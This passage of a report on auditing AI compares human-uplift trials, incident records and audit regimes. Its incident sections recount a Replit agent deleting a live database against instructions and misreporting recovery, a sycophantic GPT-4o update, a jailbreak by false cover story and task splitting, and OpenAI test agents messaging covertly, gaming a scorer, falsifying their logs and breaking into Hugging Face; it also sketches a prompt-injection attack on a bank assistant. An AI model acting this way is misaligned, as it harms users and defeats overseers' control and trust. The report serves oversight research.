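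When tested alone on the same ten scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

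Bean and colleagues used the conversations to trace where correct answers got lost. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, so roughly a quarter of the cases that a model could solve alone had gone wrong before participants gave their answers. Many participants had left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. When the model did mention a relevant condition, participants still failed to include one in their own answer about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

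Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, which could have been fatal. Rabanser and colleagues measured the same sensitivity to rewording in agents.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these failures. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In some cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 per cent. The researchers also replaced the participants with AI models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often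 than real people did, and struggled with different scenarios. An auditor who used simulated customers to test the bank's assistant could therefore misjudge both the error rate and the causes of error.

The trial is limited because its participants were not ill or frightened, each earned only £2.25, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, which would address one of the main causes of failure. But any improvement would have to be tested with people, because the 2024 models were already nearly perfect at naming conditions when tested alone.

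Professionals can have the same problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and the AI alone outperformed them in both cases. In another study, physicians with a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than physicians without one, and the model alone outperformed both groups.

### When a model's score overstates what people can do

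In biology and medicine, people with AI often did worse than one would expect from the model's score. The trials that found large effects mostly fit this pattern too. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent on a molecular biology test, while the best model alone scored 49.2 per cent. In Amazon's study, experts rated at least some of the model's instructions as expert-level in all four areas, including 69 per cent of those for chemical attacks. However, only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

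A model can give its users a large uplift even if they score far below what it could score alone. On a difficult test, novices may go from almost zero to 25 per cent with a model that could have scored 49 per cent.

On a test about human pathogens, however, the assisted novices in Zhang and colleagues' study matched the average model, at about 41 per cent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they scored 27.8 per cent, while the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. The novices added something here, perhaps by comparing several models' answers, though some of the questions were also available online. An auditor can't assume that a model's own score is the most its users could achieve.

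An auditor of catastrophic misuse who relies on the model's score will usually overestimate what a novice could do with the model, which errs on the side of caution, but a bank's auditor who does the same will approve an assistant that fails its customers. Trials with people are therefore more urgent for applications, even though most of the debate about uplift concerns weapons.

The caution on misuse may also not last, because an agent that does the work itself doesn't need a user who asks good questions, and because people get better at using models after release. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues distinguished how well people can use a model today from how well they will use it in a few years. A trial before release measures only how well they use it today. It also mainly measures the average participant, while an auditor of catastrophic misuse has to worry about the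 few who are most capable and persistent.

### Whether a trial fits into an audit before release

Time is the main obstacle. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks of laboratory work and published six months after it ended, while SecureBio had less than three weeks to test GPT-6.2 Astra. Unlike a benchmark, a trial also needs new participants each time it is run on a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the laboratory trial, and the researchers gave participants access to both. This kept the AI help up to date, but it means the trial didn't measure the effect of any one model.

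Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials. The interviewees considered unannounced changes to the model a serious problem. One had seen a model begin to refuse requests that it had previously answered. If that happens halfway through a trial, early and late participants have in effect used different products. Developers could prevent this by giving auditors a fixed version for the length of the trial.

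Keeping AI away from the control group is also getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants can use a chatbot at home. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI for study help, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. But if everyone already uses AI, an internet-only group no longer represents what an attacker would have without the new model. An auditor might do better to compare the new model with the best one already available, which would measure the marginal risk of releasing it.

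Researchers cannot ethically run the most informative trial of catastrophic misuse, so they recruit students in place of terrorists and have them work with a harmless virus, write a plan or answer a set of questions. Experts who score a written plan have to guess whether it would work, and a student who fails after eight weeks may be less motivated than someone prepared to spend years on the task. Outsiders also cannot check every trial, because some are kept unpublished for proprietary or security reasons, as was expected for three of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees.

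Trials of catastrophic misuse can cost far more than trials of application-level errors. Participants in the laboratory trial were paid for about 22,600 hours in total. Bean and colleagues paid their participants about £2,900 in total and collected the data in under eight weeks, despite technical problems. The bank's trial could cost less. Suppose that 70 per cent of customers find the right fee on its current website, and the bank wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 80 per cent. It would need about 290 people with the assistant and 290 without, and would pay them roughly £1,300 in total at Bean and colleagues' rate.

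Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any deployment in healthcare. At that price, it is hard to see why a company launching a medical chatbot would not do so. For dangerous capabilities, Amazon's study shows that a developer can run a large trial of written plans before release and act on the result. A laboratory trial is more useful as an occasional check on the cheaper tests. If novices in the laboratory did far better with one generation of models than with the previous one, auditors would know to take high scores on biology questions more seriously.

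Developers that release a model in stages could also compare the people who have access with those still waiting for it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that companies coordinate their rollouts with academics, since they often can't give everyone access at once. The bank could first offer its assistant to a randomly chosen tenth of its customers and compare their complaints and mistaken payments with everyone else's. This would test the assistant under real conditions at almost no extra cost, but the first customers would bear the risk of any errors.

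## Incidents and misuse in deployed systems

A bank that tests its AI assistant on a tenth of its customers can watch for mistakes. Most companies learn of their systems' mistakes when a customer complains, a journalist calls or somebody sues. The resulting rulings and reports document harm that AI systems have done, but they don't reliably show how often it happens.

### A wrong fare and a deleted database

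The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot much like the bank's assistant. Jake Moffatt needed a flight after his grandmother died in November 2022, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Airline staff later told him that this was not allowed, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages because Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", as quoted by the law firm Dentons.

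A test before launch would very probably have caught this. DWW's *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice* notes that the chatbot's answer linked to the airline's own page on bereavement fares, which contradicted it, so a tester could have found the error by asking the question and following the link. The case is weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests, since the ruling leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all, as McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out. This hardly matters for the bank, because the tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its website whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

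In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using it to build an application. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, so the deletion was an unauthorised action and not just a mistake in an assigned task. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin did restore it, so the lasting damage was small.

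Replit's agent could delete live data, and the only safeguard was a written instruction. An auditor could have found this weakness by checking the agent's permissions, without measuring how often it disobeys. Replit later separated its customers' development databases from their live ones, a change that such an auditor would have recommended.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers and people who represent themselves have been submitting court papers with citations that an AI system made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions in such cases. It grew from 712 cases in December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), to 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

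Charlotin's quarterly counts for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the first weeks of the fourth quarter. He mostly credits better models, but some of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The four counts total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held at the end of December 2025. He evidently finds many decisions months after courts issue them, so the third quarter's count will probably rise more than the first quarter's.

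LawDistrict, an online legal service, analysed 3,609 AI errors in court filings. According to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, 53 per cent were citations of cases that do not exist, 26 per cent misdescribed real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. People without a lawyer were responsible for 60 per cent of the American cases. Recorded fines totalled more than $1.15 million, a modest sum given that there were 1,100 American cases between January 2025 and June 2026 alone.

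Some people suffered much worse consequences than a fine. Charlotin's database includes a prosecutor whom Georgia's highest court barred from appearing before it for six months, and a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. In October 2026, a US appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, vacated an injunction in a dispute over teaching in Mississippi's schools and gave the case to another judge. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and that the judge's earlier restraining order cited a non-existent appeal decision, invented passages of legislation and attributed declarations to people who did not exist. The judge called the errors clerical. The people who lost the injunction had no say in how the judge's staff did their research.

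This kind of error is easy to test for, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found false or unsupported material in 17 to 33 per cent of answers from legal research tools, even though the tools look up real sources first. At a rate of 17 per cent, an auditor who asked 20 independent questions would have about a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one such answer. Errors about real cases take longer to find, because the citation is valid and someone has to read the judgment.

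But an audit of legal products would miss many of the cases, because people also use general products for legal work. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report on a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search, and there was no legal assistant for an auditor to examine. The search company could measure how often its AI answers contain invented cases, and the prosecution service could require its lawyers to open every case they cite.

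Charlotin does not regard hallucinations as a major problem, given how few cases he has found. His count of 2,334 cases can't settle this, because it includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Nobody knows how many court papers people write with AI, so the rate of such cases can't be calculated.

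### How OpenAI released a model that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's unusually detailed account of the failed release, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), shows which risks could stop a launch at the time and which could not.

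The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launching an update, OpenAI used several kinds of check:

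- automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked with the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks"
- safety evaluations, mostly of direct harm by a malicious user, along with answers about subjects such as suicide and health
- tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and red-teaming, when the model might be at the frontier
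- a trial that gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance. The company launched the new version on the basis of the test and trial results, despite the expert testers' concerns, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

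By Sunday, 27 April, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The account includes no estimate of how many people the update harmed, or how badly.

The OpenAI safety evaluations that could block a launch were mainly about malicious users. The company also tested for false answers and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to decide whether to launch. The failure that got through was in ordinary use, where the company's procedure was looser. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is an indirect measure or a tester's judgement and the user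 trial looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let volunteers try some versions early, and publish known limitations even with small updates. It did not say how much sycophancy or how many false answers would be enough to block a launch.

An outside auditor could probably have caught the problem with a few hundred conversations in which users describe bad plans or unfounded suspicions, scored by someone with no stake in whether the users were pleased. But the audit would have had to be timed to this particular update, which was the latest in a series to a year-old model and which OpenAI thought too subtle to announce. A rule requiring audits only for new models would not have applied.

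The episode also counts against the argument that commercial pressure makes companies fix ordinary errors, because the customers in the trial preferred the faulty version.

### An espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, broke into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent about ten days investigating, closed the accounts it found and notified the victims.

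The hackers got around Claude's refusals by claiming to work for a security company testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from searching for weaknesses to sorting stolen data, while people made a handful of important decisions in each campaign. Most of the hacking tools were ones anybody can obtain, so Claude mainly contributed labour and speed. It sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

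Outsiders could confirm little of this because Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other security teams usually use to check such a report. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent rests on the company's reading of its logs. It is plausible given what later models have done on simulated networks, but an auditor should treat it as one company's claim.

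The campaign was serious misuse but not catastrophic, because nobody died and the damage was not on that scale. Auditors can still learn from it how to test for the worst cases. A red team that submits one obviously malicious request at a time would have seen refusals and might have passed the model. To reproduce this attack, testers would have to spread it over many innocent-looking requests and add a false cover story. Even that test would not cover account monitoring, the safeguard that ended the campaign, because an auditor can't assess it by questioning the model.

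### The break-in at Hugging Face

The evidence is much better for an attack that no person ordered. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking skills.

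The test, ExploitGym, is a set of capture-the-flag challenges in which the model must find a hidden string (the flag). OpenAI ran it in sandboxes without internet access and with some safeguards off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks may have no known solution. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

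The agents were supposed to work alone, but they all had access to Artifactory, an internal store of installable software, and they learned to leave messages there in folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory over about five days. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

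Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They believed the scoring program would also read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained flags, so they looked for a way to deceive it. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group, and one assigned tasks to hundreds of others. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face access tokens that users had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run commands.

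According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, accessed some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They then gained administrator access to a cluster of machines in OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

The attack did not help the agents in the test. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so many had passed days earlier without knowing it. The two investigations differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI emphasises agents that searched for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The remedy depends on the motive, because keeping the answers offline would stop agents from looking them up but not from attacking the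 scorer to study it.

Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but most joined anyway. During the main phase, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board soon took part. A test of whether a model knows right from wrong would therefore have been falsely reassuring.

At least 20 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained small falsified passages, in which an agent had replaced the command it appeared to run with another. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, not people. But an auditor who relied on the same records would be fooled too, unless a separate system that the agents couldn't reach had logged their actions.

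### Warnings that OpenAI missed

According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the technical report, the company regards the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI had two months of warnings, and the dates suggest a failure to pass on information as well.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file | No response recorded |
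| Late May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | An internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access; those who later handled the July outage did not know their significance |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights and scanned the internal network | An alert led responders to the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took it offline, removed shared credentials, blocked known flaws and resumed the tests |
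| 8–13 July | Built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 13–19 July | Broke into an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led it to begin stopping the tests |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The 27 June decision is the hardest to defend because responders had by then traced both the message board and the network scan to the same kind of test.

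Outsiders have confirmed far more about this incident than about the espionage case, because the victim, Hugging Face, also investigated and published its own account. One of its authors told Fortune (2026) that the agent had seemed to be mapping out what it could do, not trying to break things. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, received over a thousand unedited records and took no payment.

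Their inquiry was narrow, however. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This left out most of the warnings in the table, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they state that, unless noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a comment on the online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader objects that OpenAI took credit for an independent investigation whose terms it had set, and asks for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. METR has since called for root cause investigations, which would examine whether particular training runs produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. These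 could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Harm before any release

The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so an audit timed to a public release would never have taken place for it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, an auditor could have correctly found those products well protected in the same month that agents at the company were breaking into someone else's servers.

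Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for a mistake in which an auditor checks a company's most visible or best-behaved system and readers assume the result applies to the whole company. AI companies also have unreleased versions, research models and internal tools, some with wider permissions than the public product.

OpenAI was not the only developer to have such incidents. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the first in April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and that the package ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during misconfigured tests.

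When audits of catastrophic misuse test a model without safeguards and give it good tools and plenty of time, they show what it could do for an attacker, but they also make unauthorised actions like these more likely and more harmful. Someone therefore has to examine the test environment before the test begins. An auditor at OpenAI might have asked whether the software store could reach the internet, why so many agents shared one password to it, and who had the authority to stop a run.

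An auditor might not have prevented the attack. The agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and OpenAI had believed its sandboxes were secure, so a single inspection in April could have found no problems. Evidence that the sandboxes were failing accumulated between May and July, so an auditor would have needed to keep monitoring them, or at least to receive the alerts. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from aviation and nuclear power, where near misses are often early signs of a later failure.

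### What 300 incident reports contain

Individual cases show what can happen, but knowing the full range of incidents would help in deciding what an audit should cover. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. Brundage and colleagues reviewed its 300 most recent entries to see whether they fit the four kinds of risk in their proposal: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and harms that arise from interactions between people and AI, such as emotional dependence.

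The researchers set aside incidents that did not involve frontier AI, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, and incidents without very significant harm, such as a book on machine learning that contained invented citations. The four categories covered every remaining entry.

This supports a broad scope for audits, since the reports did not all fall under misuse. But Brundage and colleagues don't say how many entries fell into each category or how many they set aside, so we can't tell from the review whether misuse or error is more common. The second exclusion also deserves more doubt than they give it. Invented citations in a book embarrass its author, but the same fault in a court order contributed to the teachers in Mississippi losing their injunction, and courts have dealt with it in more than 2,000 cases. Whether such an error is minor depends on where and how often it happens,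 which can't be determined from a single report.

### Why incident counts mislead

An incident can be counted only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and makes it public. Invented citations in court filings are unusually likely to meet all three conditions, because an opposing lawyer is paid to look up the cases, a fake one is easy to expose, and the judge writes a public decision. Charlotin's coverage is best for the United States because court records are easier to get there, so a comparison between countries would partly reflect how open their courts are.

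Errors in most other products leave less evidence. Moffatt went to a tribunal over $650.88, which few people would do. If the chatbot gave other customers the same answer, some of them probably paid the full fare and never complained. The record therefore over-represents errors that judges and journalists see, and the total number of ordinary errors is certainly much larger than any database shows.

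Misuse is even harder to detect because the people responsible hide it. A company that suffers a break-in may never learn that the attacker used AI. Hugging Face did recognise that an AI system was involved but could not identify the model until OpenAI came forward. When someone misuses a hosted model, often only the developer has good evidence, and it chooses what to publish. Brundage and colleagues add that developers may reveal less as misuse grows, to avoid teaching other criminals. With open-weight models, the developer has no logs.

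Differences in how developers detect and disclose misuse also distort comparisons between companies. Anthropic publicly reported the use of Claude for espionage in its account of GTG-1002. A developer that never looked for such campaigns, or did not disclose them, would have a cleaner record even if its misuse problem were worse.

An auditor can't use the proportions in an incident database to divide her time without some idea of how often each kind of incident becomes public. Suppose a database lists 90 ordinary errors and 10 cases of misuse. If one error in 100 becomes public but only one case of misuse in 1,000, the true numbers are 9,000 and 10,000, so misuse is slightly more common even though the database lists nine times as many errors. If the two rates are reversed, there are 90,000 errors and 1,000 cases of misuse. The auditor can still use individual cases to write tests. Based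 on Air Canada's mistake, for example, she could check that a chatbot's answer matches the page it links to.

Scaling up the number of recorded incidents doesn't help estimate the risk of catastrophes that haven't happened, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. A clean record is also weak evidence that a more capable model will be safe. Even so, other industries have often waited for a disaster before requiring safety checks. Brundage and colleagues point out that the United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a poisonous drug, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937.

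The Hugging Face attack shows how quickly a reassuring incident record can become outdated. An auditor searching public reports in June 2026 would have found no case of hundreds of AI agents working together to break into a company. By the end of that month, agents in OpenAI's research environment were already trading stolen credentials.

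## One audit regime or several

An audit regime sets the rules for who audits, what they examine, which criteria they use, and what follows from the result. One regime could cover research systems, released models and finished products, or several could divide them up. An auditor who examined only OpenAI's public products in July 2026 would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, as would an auditor of a bank's assistant. Regime designs differ mainly in what is audited and who audits it.

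### Auditing the whole company

The broadest design comes from Brundage and colleagues. The four categories of risk that they checked against incident reports include most of what both auditors worry about. They want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. Portfolio blindness, which the previous section described, is one way this happens. They give three more:

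- The developer changes a filter, tool or instruction after the audit, so the findings no longer describe what customers use.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together.
- The developer protects its public programming interface well but guards the model's weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor approved.

At the hypothetical bank, tools that each pass their own test could easily be dangerous in combination. Suppose one tool lets the assistant read a customer's balance and another lets it display links. Hidden instructions in a payment reference could make the assistant put the balance into a link to a fraudster's website, and the fraudster would receive the balance when the customer clicked the link.

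Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much readers can rely on an auditor's conclusions. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with classifiers on or off, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
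| 2 | Months | Deeper access to the main systems, safety documents, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Problems in whatever she did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

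A high level means that the auditor is highly confident in her conclusions, even if she concludes that the company's safeguards are poor. At level 1, she might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, she would repeat some of the company's evaluations to check that it ran them as described. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2, in the near term, for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

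They don't think a single kind of audit can serve every purpose. A business choosing a supplier mainly wants to reduce its uncertainty, while two governments that distrust each other need proof that neither is cheating. The governments would need a stronger audit than the business does, and that audit would be too expensive for the business.

The proposal covers many risks but applies to only a few companies. It excludes businesses that only deploy other companies' models, such as the bank. Brundage and colleagues expect audits of particular products and industries to supplement theirs, but do not design them. Under their proposal alone, auditors would examine the model behind the bank's fee assistant but would not check the fees the assistant quotes.

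### Three layers of audit

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) does include the bank. It proposes governance audits of the developer's procedures, model audits before release, and application audits of products built on the model. One part of an application audit checks whether a product's purpose is lawful and fits the developer's intended uses for the model, and the other checks how the product affects people before and after launch.

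Each audit would supply information for the others. If the model's auditor finds that the model tends to invent figures when a document doesn't contain the answer, the bank's auditor knows to test the bank's system with a question about a fee that is missing from the schedule. If the bank's records later show another recurring mistake, the developer can correct it in the next version, and the governance auditor can check that the developer has a procedure for using such reports.

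Some risks suit only one layer of audit. Mökander and colleagues argue that an auditor can check a model for biased training data, but can say little about unjust discrimination until she knows what the model will be used for and in which country, since both affect what counts as unjust. They also argue that a model that does well on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test with 817 questions on 38 subjects, may still be unreliable in a specialised field.

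Catastrophic misuse fits less well into their design as written. They suggest that model audits cover at least performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness, but they don't list dangerous capabilities. They deal with malicious use mainly in the governance audit, through licences and rules about who gets access. Their list for model audits is open, so an auditor today could add tests for biological or cyber capabilities, but would have to take the methods from elsewhere.

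Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for developers and use application audits more selectively. They do not propose governance audits of deployers, because so many businesses build on these models. This leaves a gap at the bank, where someone has to be responsible for retesting the assistant when the developer updates the model. An auditor who examines only the assistant's answers may never ask who that is.

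### Public inspectors and private auditors

Under either design, governments could do the auditing themselves or leave it to private auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine established regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, nuclear cybersecurity, radio devices and company accounts. Public bodies tended to be more involved where failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was costly, the evidence was sensitive and a few companies dominated the industry. Private auditors did more of the auditing where there were many products to check and the tests were standard, as with radio devices.

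Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public supervision could handle governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute already does some of the work they would give to public bodies, but only when developers agree.

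Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of public auditors. They scaled the staff numbers of existing regulators to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. This gave 100 to 200 people with medical device regulation as the model, 600 to 900 with aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 with nuclear cybersecurity. They acknowledge that an industry's revenue may be a poor guide to how many audits it needs. The estimates also span a twentyfold range, so they support little more than the conclusion that a few dozen people would not be enough.

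Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, with governments setting standards and punishing negligence. They doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough experts, and they worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. The historical cases don't settle which view is right, because Stein and colleagues describe how industries divide the work but did not measure which division works best. In their data, aviation has heavy public involvement, yet Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting companies certify themselves. A public regulator had formal authority over the aircraft's certification but delegated too much of the checking.

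Stein and colleagues' study does not cover product audits, but their reasoning suggests dividing the work between government and private auditors. A few developers with sensitive, poorly understood models resemble nuclear plants, and thousands of chatbots resemble radio devices. If these comparisons hold, government testers would examine the bank's model for weapons risks, and a private firm would examine the bank's assistant.

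### A commercial certificate that covers both risks

Businesses can already buy a certificate that mentions both risks. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that AIUC launched it in 2025 and presents it as the agent equivalent of SOC 2, the security certification. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

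AIUC-1 treats the two risks differently. Its reliability controls include testing for false answers and unauthorised tool calls, according to the summary by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The controls on catastrophe come under "society" and, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, require a company to "implement or document guardrails" against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse.

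The words "or document" in AIUC-1 let a bank describe the developer's safeguards instead of testing them, which is sensible because a bank has no biologists to test whether its model could help with a pathogen. But if the certificate rests on that description, it adds no new evidence about catastrophic misuse. It shows only that the bank knows which safeguards it depends on, and evidence that they work would still have to come from an audit of the model. AIUC-1 therefore covers both risks by name but is mainly useful for application-level errors and unauthorised actions.

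According to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, by the standards body BSI, AIUC-1 certification combines adversarial testing with an audit of the company's policies and processes, and BSI offers the audit. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, welcomes a joint offering from AIUC and AICPA, a professional body for accountants, that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2 and includes quarterly retesting. Quarterly tests roughly match the pace of major model releases, which Gomez and colleagues put at one about every 110 days, but a deployer can change its instructions or add a tool more often than that.

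AIUC's interests partly support careful testing. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work at AIUC, describe its standard as one for underwriting, or deciding what insurance to offer and at what price. An insurer that pays for an agent's wrong answers wants to know how often they happen. It has less reason to examine a catastrophe whose damage would far exceed any policy's limit, because it would pay for only part of that damage, much as a developer may not pay for all the harm its model contributes to.

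### What a single regime could share

Both auditors need access to the same model, which is an argument for one regime, but they need different kinds of access. An auditor of catastrophic misuse needs a version without safeguards and may need to examine the model's internal workings. Mökander and colleagues think an application's auditor can usually work from inputs, outputs and public documents. Giving the bank's auditor the version without safeguards would help her little and create another way for it to leak.

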